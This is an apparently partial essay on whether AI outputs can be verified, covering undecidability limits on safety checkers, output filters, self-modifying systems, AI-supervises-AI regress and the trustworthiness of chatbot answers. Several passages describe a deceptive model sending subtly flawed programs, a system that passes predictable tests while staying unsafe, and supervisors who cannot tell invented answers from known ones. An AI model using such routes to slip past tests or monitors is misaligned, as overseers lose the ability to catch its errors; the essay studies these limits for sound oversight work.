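- It is complete if it certifies every safe system.
- It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, as the problem gets larger.

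Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier for highly capable systems can be sound, complete and fast. A verifier can have two of these properties. One that rejects everything is sound and fast, and one that accepts everything is complete and fast. For a system with finite memory, a search through every possible state is sound and complete, but it may take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

The argument for this trilemma has two parts. If the verifier must cover unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic also leaves some truths unproved, and these may include that a particular AI is safe. If the verifier only has to cover finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety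 requirement, whether it holds in all finite systems. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* likewise uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave in undecidable ways.

### From every program to one program

No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they halt, but a loop that counts to ten clearly does. Whether a single program halts on a single input is always decidable. It either halts or runs forever, so the correct answer is given either by a program that always prints "halts" or by one that always prints "runs forever", though it can be difficult to know which.

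People have settled whether programs halt for a very large collection of them. Turing's theorem concerns Turing machines, simplified computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A machine's size is the number of states in its table. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration to find the longest that a five-state machine can run, from a blank tape, before it halts. This meant deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The collaboration finished in July 2024 with a computer-checked proof that any such machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will run forever.

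Nobody has been able to prove whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever halts. It in effect generates the numbers 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, ..., multiplying by 1.5 each time and rounding down, and it halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so mathematicians expect it to run forever, but they have no proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) calls it the smallest open problem in mathematics, measured by the size of the machine. *At the Limits of Computability* (October 2026) still described the halting of machines like Antihydra as an open problem.

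If a model states without proof that Antihydra never halts, nobody can check the statement today, so local scepticism about that output is correct. But this depends on what mathematicians currently know about Antihydra, and a proof could change it.

A theorem about a class of problems may reveal little about a particular member of that class. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. As *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) explains, John Conway showed in 1972 that halting is undecidable for a broad family of rules of this kind, but his result does not directly imply anything about this particular rule. Similarly, an undecidability result about AI systems in general does not directly imply anything about a particular AI system.

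Unlike Turing machines, real computers also have finite memory. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If it runs for more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps without halting, it must have been in some state twice, and with no new input it will repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for that long will therefore always show whether it halts. Gumbau Mezquita concedes more generally that an exhaustive search can certify any one fixed finite system.

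Listing every state may take too long, however. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and stepping through them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A laptop has billions of bits. Gumbau Mezquita argues that, on a standard assumption, the hardest cases have no efficient shortcut, but adds that not every case is hard. For example, we can see that a loop counting to ten will stop without listing the laptop's states.

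### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 is easier than finding the factors, and many people expect AI outputs in general to be easier to check than to produce. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, offers a counterexample. It is trivial to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can verify halting for every program. He suspects that people get their expectation from a class of problems called NP. Checking is unsurprisingly the easier part there, because computer scientists define NP roughly as the problems whose solutions are easy to check.

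The reply is that the two tasks in his example are mismatched. The writer chooses which program to write, while the verifier must handle every program that anyone could write. A user who asks a model for a program has only that one to check. If the model delivers something like Antihydra, the user can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts, for example because it limits its number of steps.

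Wentworth's side can answer that this assumes the user notices the problem. A deceptive model would send a program that looked fine but failed on one unusual input, rather than Antihydra, and the user would have no reason to send it back. His critics respond that people can usually confirm such a flaw quickly once it is pointed out, so a second AI could do the searching. They can add that there are no known flaws that experts fail to recognise even when shown them, but this is weak evidence, because people would tend not to notice such flaws if they existed.

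Turing's theorem doesn't settle this dispute. Whether a check catches hidden flaws depends on the check and on who is trying to evade it. People disagree similarly about whether research is easier to judge than to produce.

Chess provides a better example of a single output that is hard to check. Suppose a model recommends a move as the best one. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and checking each in turn would identify the best. Finding the best move therefore takes at most about 35 times as long as checking one, so if finding it is extremely hard, checking must be nearly as hard.

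Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a big enough table could list the result of each one. Mathematicians therefore study how hard chess is on boards of any size. Gumbau Mezquita calls this generalised chess PSPACE-complete, that is, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But according to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, that is, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

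Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020) explain both labels in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems*. Deciding whether a player can force a win is PSPACE-complete if the win must come within a number of moves polynomial in the size of the board, and EXPTIME-complete if there is no limit on the number of moves. Gumbau Mezquita's label therefore fits only the version with the limit. The difference matters because mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but only suspect this of PSPACE-complete problems.

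Even so, many claims about chess are easy to check. If the model says that a move forces checkmate in two, a player can go through every reply. Brunner and colleagues note that the problem takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of moves. The difficulty is in checking that a move is the best one, which a player who only wants a good move doesn't need to know.

### Ways round the theorems, and their price

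Turing's proof assumes a checker that always answers, so Contrary does not refute a checker that can answer "don't know". The collaboration that studied five-state machines used programs of this kind, called deciders, which answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Blanchard and colleagues explain that each decider specialises in one type of endless behaviour, so one decider can settle whether a machine halts when another answers UNKNOWN.

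The price is that the checker fails to certify some good programs, including some that people can easily verify for themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove this for any AI system that is "accurate", meaning that it never makes a false claim but may abstain, and "trusted", meaning that people assume it is accurate. They construct a program, here called G, whose input is another program P together with a record of the AI system's run on P. G works as follows:

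1. Check that the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P halts on every input.
2. If it doesn't, stop.
3. If it does, run P on that same input and return a different output from P's.

If the AI system is accurate, G always halts, because it only runs programs that halt. Anyone who trusts the system can quickly follow this proof. But the system can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that verdict, and G would have to return an output different from its own output.

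Developers could add G to the programs that the system certifies, but the new system would have a G of its own. A time limit doesn't remove the problem. For any limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it will not halt within T steps, but an accurate system has to run for nearly T steps before it can confirm this. Panigrahy and Sharan describe these as worst-case results and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. G is also very unusual because it tests the AI system's own reasoning, so a user who asks for payroll software is unlikely to receive such a program by accident.

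Melo and colleagues propose using only systems that always halt. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts. In principle, someone could try every possible input and judge each output, but there are too many to test in practice. With 8 bits per character, there are 2³²⁰ possible 40-character messages, or about 10⁹⁶.

Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to filter the network's outputs. A second program, which they call a judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. The combined system meets the judge's standard on every input, even though nobody has verified the network. The filter takes extra computing time and may replace useful answers. It also leaves the specification gap in place, because somebody has to write a judge that captures what users want. They regard this as the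 main practical difficulty.

The guarantee can also fail when a developer puts the model in a loop. An AI agent calls a model repeatedly until it finishes a task, and the agent may never finish even if every call does. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the total number of steps or design the system so that it must reach a final state. They also stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, although halting makes it possible to find out whether it is.

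The other way to get around the theorems is to require a proof with each program. A small, fast checker then examines the proof, so nobody needs a general method for analysing programs. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI system working under this rule could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complex for the checker. By Gödel's theorem, some true claims about safety may have no proof in the chosen formal system. These losses matter less when a different program would do the same job and come with a proof. Programmers already deliver some software with proofs.

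### Systems that change, and systems that supervise

A proof about a program may not apply to later versions of it. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification considers a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor, and concerns whether the successor has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the original. The theorem has three main conditions. The successor's behaviour must depend only on what the original does, not on how its code is written. A program that never answers anything must count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

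Under these conditions, no algorithm can answer the question for every program. Rice's theorem applies because "keeps its status under this rule" is itself a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can start from a system already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. This does not follow, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The example counts a program as safe if it answers every input, and the rule that produces its successor keeps the answer to input 0 but makes the program run forever on all other inputs. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct whenever the starting program is safe.

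The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "0" to question 0, and each successor runs the old program on question 1 before giving this answer. The successor of a safe program is then safe only if the old program halts on question 1, and no algorithm can decide for every safe program whether it does.

So much depends on how a system can change, which developers can partly control. A system that can rewrite everything except its filter will keep meeting the filter's standard as long as each new version still halts. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of changes, though this limit would make the system less able to improve. Yampolskiy has suggested that each generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to examine.

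Regular testing is a weaker safeguard. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that passes every test but is never safe. In the example, testers try inputs 0 to 10 on day 10, inputs 0 to 11 on day 11, and so on. The system changes every day so that it is right on exactly the inputs in that day's test and wrong on all the others.

This system works only because the tests are predictable. If testers wait until the day's version is final and then draw 50 questions at random from those that users ask, a version that gets 10% of users' questions wrong has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of passing. Random tests would still probably miss an error that affects one question in a million. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that whether any real system behaves like this is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

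Some researchers hope to have AI systems supervise one another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to a regress. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will have blind spots where that system could misbehave. A supervisor strong enough to avoid blind spots is itself a general, self-modifying system, so it needs a supervisor too, and adding more levels still leaves the top one uncertified.

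This argument assumes that a supervisor must verify everything the other system might ever do. Checking one output can take far less ability, as the factorisation of 8051 shows. The theorem also assumes that supervisors modify themselves, but developers can keep a supervisor fixed while they use it. However, a weak supervisor may well miss a flaw in a research plan that a stronger one would see.

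### What survives, and what it applies to

Two conclusions still hold despite these replies. Nobody will ever build a universal checker, one that correctly determines whether a program is safe for every program. And no one-off certificate can guarantee the safety of a system that may later change in any way at all. If a company advertises either product, a customer can reject the claim without testing anything.

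But most of these theorems concern systems rather than single outputs. Whether a model is safe on every input depends on an unlimited number of outputs, while a tenant sending a letter may have just one citation to check. The halting problem concerns programs, so it has no bearing on what a court held. When the output is a program, the user still has only that program to check. The theorems also apply equally to programs that people write, so they give no reason to trust a human programmer's code over a model's.

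The theorems matter more when a system produces outputs faster than anyone can check them. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a company that lets it act unchecked is relying on a claim about the whole system. The company can rely less on this claim by filtering every action, limiting the number of steps, or requiring a proof before the most dangerous actions. These measures will slow the agent and sometimes make it abandon a safe action.

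## The argument that chatbots defeat the usual ways of judging a source

The undecidability theorems concern programs, so they don't help a tenant decide whether to believe what a chatbot wrote about deposits. The philosopher Magnus takes up that more ordinary question in *On trusting chatbots*. Most people believe an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although such websites are sometimes wrong. Magnus asks whether anyone should believe a chatbot even to that extent without confirming the answer elsewhere.

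The argument is that people have a handful of methods for deciding which sources to believe, and that these methods work much better on people and websites than on chatbots. The high-standards objection fails against this doubt because shop websites meet the standard. The generality objection is weaker than before because the argument is about chatbots in particular.

### Five ways of judging a source

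People often believe a claim because it comes from an authority, such as a medical textbook. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has learned how people write about the world but has no independent contact with it. It produces sentences without regard for whether they are true, which is what philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". Magnus imagines a program that learned chess from everything people have written about the game, including gossip. It might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

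One objection is based on an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on records of Othello games and found that it had an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on game records, while a chatbot's training text mixes games with many other kinds of text, including essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*.

The argument about authority proves less than it seems to. A shop's stock counter has no concern for truth either, but people trust it because it draws on the shop's records and is usually right. A chatbot's indifference to truth therefore matters less than whether its answers are similarly connected to the facts and as reliable.

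Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually studied physics, so that style is some evidence of knowledge. This inference fails for chatbots, because training makes their prose resemble an expert's whether or not the content is right.

A reader can also ask whether a claim is plausible in itself, but Magnus thinks this can only help a reader reject a chatbot's claims, not accept them. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a view in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers call by that name. ChatGPT replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject this answer without knowing any philosophy, because two of the three surnames don't match the thesis's name. But a plausible answer from a chatbot deserves less trust than one from a person, because people usually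 give some sign when they are guessing, while a chatbot may state a guess and a fact in the same tone.

Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. It works with human experts because an expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT only to describe the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it answered that it had no information. When Magnus asked first about inductive risk, a much-discussed related topic, ChatGPT's answer could be pretty good, but it then produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk would therefore have found ChatGPT reliable and gone on to believe something false. The test itself helped cause the error, because the earlier question prompted ChatGPT to answer when it would otherwise have declined.

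The remaining method is sampling, or consulting several sources and believing only what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot again, or a different one, adds little. One lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real and got the false answer that they were. Consulting a chatbot together with more traditional sources works better, but Magnus asks why one would then consult the chatbot at all.

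One answer is that a case about deposits, like the factors of 8051, can be much harder to find than to check.

Magnus concludes that chatbots frustrate many of the usual methods of judging a source, which leaves it unclear how people ought to use chatbots. The survey "does not decisively prove that chatbots cannot be trusted", because readers may have other methods or may combine these five.

### What has changed since ChatGPT 3.5

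The thesis takes its example from ChatGPT 3.5 between its release in late 2022 and the end of 2023. That chatbot answered from what it had learned in training and could not look anything up. Many current chatbots can search the web and link to what they find. A chatbot that links to a court's judgment is connected to it somewhat as the shop website is connected to its records, and the reader can follow the link. This weakens the argument about authority.

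If a current chatbot described the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis correctly, that would not show much about its reliability. As Magnus points out, when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly criticised, the company may have improved the chatbot in general or only fixed that one mistake.

A broader test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers out of 16. For the same five models, this estimate averaged 86%.

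If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

Asking the same model again can expose an error of the second kind, because the answers will differ, but it may not expose one of the first kind. Asking a different model is not an independent check either, so agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. In one group of spatial questions, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 failures in 108 tries at that variant, and only 11 at the other three combined. Two models that fail the same question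 may still give different wrong answers, which would alert the reader.

The results support Magnus on calibration too. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Two of the models' weakest areas were counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Someone who trusts a model to count objects because it has just solved a hard logic puzzle is relying on a pattern that holds for people but not for models.

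The test probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong during development, and they allowed no search or other tools. People answered only 91% of the groups' original questions correctly, even though the researchers had removed every group whose original question was solved by fewer than three in four people. A reader who distrusts a model because it is right only 97% of the time therefore needs a further reason to trust a person.

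### Why a single reliability figure means little

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. To apply this to the tenant, we have to say which process produced the answer. It could be "asking a chatbot", "asking this model", "asking this model about housing law", or "asking this model this question, in these words, after this conversation". The tenant's answer is an instance of all four, and each may have a different error rate. This is the reference-class problem, which philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. Magnus raises it for chatbots and adds that companies keep changing them, so an error rate from last month may no longer hold.

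Accuracy can vary greatly between kinds of question. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), which covers 21 models, the median accuracy was 94% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy also depends on wording. Of the GSM8K problems that the median model got wrong in their original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording. Of those it originally got right, it failed 18% in at least one other wording, and this figure ranged from 8% to 82% across models.

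Reliability can even depend on a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at two settings and estimated its chance of getting all 16 answers right:

| Reasoning effort | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Vision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Low | 55.1% | 66.8% |

At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon is much more reliable on symbols than on pictures, but at low effort it is more reliable on pictures. A user could not learn this from a single reliability figure for the model, and a figure for chatbots in general would be even less informative.

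The argument that chatbots deserve trust because they are 97% accurate has the same problem as the argument that nobody should believe them because they are unreliable. Both rely on a single figure for every model and topic. A sceptic could argue more cautiously that users should suspend judgment because they do not know the accuracy rate for the answer in front of them. This is reasonable advice for a user who has no information about the rate, but it stops applying once somebody has measured it for that kind of task.

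Error rates are harder to measure for a narrower class of outputs, because it contains fewer past examples. Suppose a librarian can find only 20 earlier citations that match the tenant's in model, topic and wording, and all 20 are correct. A model with a 14% error rate would produce 20 correct citations in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰), so this record barely rules out a rate that high. The librarian could estimate an error rate more precisely from 2,000 legal citations of every kind, but that rate would be less relevant to the tenant's citation. No formula determines how narrow the class should be, but it makes sense to hold fixed what is known to matter, such as the model, its settings and the type of task, and to average over the rest.

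Kelly and colleagues also found that a model's failure on one variant of a question only weakly predicted failure on the others. Users can therefore use a rate measured for a task to judge how much checking the outputs need, but not to identify which outputs are wrong.

### Does it matter that nobody answers for the output?

If a lawyer misreports what a court held, the tenant can hold the lawyer to account. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that AI outputs are not testimony at all, because no such accountability is possible. They build on the work of Robert Brandom, a philosopher who treats assertions as commitments. The argument runs:

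1. To assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So these outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything, unless a person vouches for them.

Sparrow and Flenady describe step 2 as close to a consensus among writers on AI ethics. Step 4 is more doubtful. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks and accept that a person may watch a machine over time and conclude that its outputs track the facts. If so, an output can be evidence without being testimony. They would reply that whoever draws this conclusion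 is then responsible for it. That seems right, but someone who reads a thermometer is also responsible for what they conclude from it.

They also accept that people do not always need to understand how a machine works before relying on it, and that a good record observed by someone with sound judgment may be enough. This idea also matters for AI in medicine.

The argument barely applies to outputs that users can check for themselves. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97 to check a chatbot's answer relies on their own arithmetic, and a tenant who reads the judgment relies on the court. Sparrow and Flenady can accept this, because in both cases a person now vouches for the claim.

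The argument has more force for the two-year research plan, much of which a funder has to take on trust. A professor who proposes a bad plan may lose their reputation, which gives them a reason to be careful. A model has no reputation to lose in this way, so the funder has good reason to ask which person or company will answer for the plan.

### Supervisors who see only text

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that, in some cases, a reader who cannot check a claim has no way to tell from the text whether the model knew the answer or made it up. In their setup, a supervisor sees a question and the model's written response, but none of the probabilities or other computations behind it.

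One of their examples is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. Their first theorem concerns a model that responds to the question alone, without looking anything up, so the probability of each possible response is the same whether or not the study exists. To be honest in both cases, by their definition, the model would have to give the correct conclusion more than half the time and also decline more than half the time, which is impossible.

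This theorem shows that no single model of this kind can be honest in both possible worlds, but a model only has to be honest in the actual one. If the study exists and the model learned about it in training, the theorem does not prevent the model from answering correctly. The theorem matters more for facts that change after training ends.

The second theorem lets the model consult documents, so that it could in principle tell the two cases apart, and asks whether a supervisor could train it to do so. Mason and Anand make three assumptions:

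- The supervisor's rewards depend only on the question, the response, and the result of a check if there is one.
- The supervisor has a limited budget and cannot run a check that exceeds it.
- There is a plausible response that would exceed the budget to check, whether or not the study exists.

When the model gives that response, the supervisor sees the same thing in both cases and so gives the same reward. Training therefore cannot teach the model to give the response in one case and decline in the other. Adding a second supervisor who sees only what the first one passes on does not help.

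The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption. It covers only claims that the supervisor lacks the resources to check, so it does not apply to a citation that the tenant can look up. The same problem arises with a human expert's letter that the reader lacks the resources to check.

Mason and Anand also measured how much extra signals help. They put 200 questions to each of four small models. Half the questions had answers, and the other half were meant to provoke invented answers, for example by asking about people who do not exist. Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. The researchers then compared ways of choosing 30% of the responses to check. A random choice would catch about 30% of the errors, raising the figure to 83% at most. Choosing by length raised it to 87.6%, because invented answers tended to be longer. Choosing by entropy, a measure of how uncertain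 the model was about each successive piece of text, raised it to 90.2%.

Access to the model's probabilities helped, but a supervisor with only the text still did better than chance. Entropy failed on citations because it was lower for invented citations than for real ones. When the researchers looked up citations and used entropy for everything else, the figure rose to 91.8%.

Asking the models how confident they were was misleading, because they tended to report more confidence when they were wrong, though this may not hold for larger models. Most users could not use entropy anyway, since Mason and Anand report that the providers of leading models typically supply only text. But a tenant can look beyond the model's text by opening a court's website.

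### Do explanations help people to check?

Chatbots can also explain their answers, but a small study found no sign that the explanations helped people judge whether the answers were right. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition-style mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with the model's explanation. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152, which could easily be chance.

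Explanations did help judges who could not work out the answer themselves. Zhu and colleagues also used language models as judges. When the models had to respond immediately, they were right 55% of the time if shown only the answer and 85% if also shown the explanation. When they could reason first, they reached 85% without any explanation.

A convincing explanation can also hide an error. The researchers followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training, using wrong answers to arithmetic problems that the judges had accepted when they saw no explanation. The model's explanations led the judges to reject 72% of these answers before the stage that trains it on people's preferences between responses, and 60% after it. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier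 finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more orderly style did not consistently help, and neither did making the less confident ones sound uncertain. The two methods that worked both added information. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each response with alternative responses and point out where they conflicted. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and flag the doubtful ones. The gains were between 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so even these methods left many errors undetected.

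Zhang and colleagues set out what a user would need in order to accept a claim without seeing inside the model. The claim must be definitely true or false. If it is false, each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing this, whatever the model says. The user must also have a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly. Suppose that a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and that the user performs the check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes with probability at most:

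1 − c(1 − q)

The user multiplies these limits together as the checks pass and accepts the claim once the product falls to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. If any check fails, the user rejects the claim. With a 5% level, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, even if the model adapts its answers to the user's earlier questions.

These conditions can be hard to meet. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time picks one at random for each check. If the schedule violates a requirement, the probability that it passes a given check is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of missing the violation to 5%. Going through the whole list twice takes only 200 checks and would miss a violated requirement 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes are independent.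 For a true claim, the model must also reliably supply the records that the user asks for.

Asking the model to clarify something does not count as a check under this scheme, because it has no known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without prescribed checks, in which one model questions another. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to graduate-level science questions, and accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones unchanged. On harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. That difference could be chance, but Haiku's acceptance of an answer to these questions was clearly no reason to believe it. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Nobody has yet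 tested whether people can perform the prescribed checks reliably enough to meet the conditions.

### Choosing which answers to check

Checking a chatbot's answers against other sources helps only if people do it. Magnus expects that people will often consult only the chatbot, much as they came to rely on websites without comparing them with older sources.

Checking only some answers is sensible if users choose them well, as the better rules did in Mason and Anand's experiment. But a user who checks only the answers that sound odd will miss fluent mistakes, and one who relies on the model's stated confidence may leave the incorrect answers until last. It is safer to choose by the type of task and the harm an error would do. For example, a tenant might check every citation in a letter but not its grammar.

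## Mathematical proofs and factorisations

Factoring a number is one of the easiest AI tasks to check. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a number with 270 digits (896 bits). It is one of a set of challenge numbers from the company behind RSA encryption, each made by multiplying two secret primes. RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can recover such primes from their product.

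Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). The computation took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 chips running continuously throughout.

In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors, so a reader can confirm the factorisation with one multiplication. Part of the check can be done by hand. The factors begin 6366 and 6472, and 6.366 × 6.472 is about 41.20, which matches the 4120 at the start of RSA-896. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which matches the 391 at the end. A laptop can multiply the full factors in far less than a second. Because RSA-896 is the product of two primes, any two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it must be those primes.

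The multiplication involves only the three numbers, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the factors. Sixteen days before RSA-896 was factored, Eric Lu announced on social media that he had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall (2026) asks whether Lu really did it with "good old pencil and paper". Lu used an AI coding agent called Devin, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The factors would be equally correct if Lu had worked them out by hand or taken them from someone else.

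How a number was factored matters to someone who wants to know whether their encryption is safe. The anonymous website *Is RSA broken?* attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same method. That estimate is an extrapolation, so it can't be checked by multiplication as a factorisation can.

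### How Lean checks a proof

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so nobody can confirm them with a single calculation. A proof can cover all the cases, but a reader may miss a mistake in it. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, lets a computer check every step. Four things matter in a Lean proof:

- The formal statement is the theorem in Lean's language, together with exact definitions of every term in it.
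- The proof term is the object that the author supplies as the proof.
- The kernel is a fairly small program that accepts or rejects the proof term.
- The list of axioms contains everything that the proof assumes without proof.

A number n is even if there is a whole number k for which n = k + k. Evidence that 8 is even therefore consists of the number 4 and a proof that 8 = 4 + 4. Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and a proof term for this claim is a function that turns evidence that n is even into evidence that n + 2 is even. It replaces k with k + 1 and supplies a proof that n + 2 = (k + 1) + (k + 1). Given the evidence for 8, the function produces the number 5 and a proof that 10 = 5 + 5.

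The kernel checks once, with n and k left as letters, that the recipe always produces a package of the right kind, instead of trying the recipe on 8, 10, 12 and so on. If the author had written k + 2 by mistake, the recipe would need a proof that n + 2 = (k + 2) + (k + 2). The right-hand side is n + 4, so no such proof exists and the kernel would reject the recipe.

The kernel checks a proof term in the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI model wrote it. Turing's theorem is no obstacle here, because the kernel doesn't have to find the proof itself.

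Almost all Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects, such as ½ and 2/4, as equal. A short command prints the axioms that any theorem depends on.

Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most mathematicians. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Both were translations of existing proofs, but AI systems now also produce Lean proofs of new theorems.

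### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The best-known quantum algorithm factors large numbers by finding a repeating pattern. Random data almost never has such a pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that, if a certain conjecture about polynomials is true, quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than classical ones on random data, at least for yes-or-no questions.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is the squared change in the polynomial's value when someone flips that variable, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

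0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so the influence of x₄ is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so the influence of x₁ is 0.02. The conjecture is that some variable always has a fairly large influence, however many variables there are. More exactly, the largest influence is at least some fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs by reading relatively few bits.

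The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used its research system with a non-public Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean also accepted the final version, which PSI published on 6 November 2026. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter version for experts. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts have now gone through the proof and understood it.

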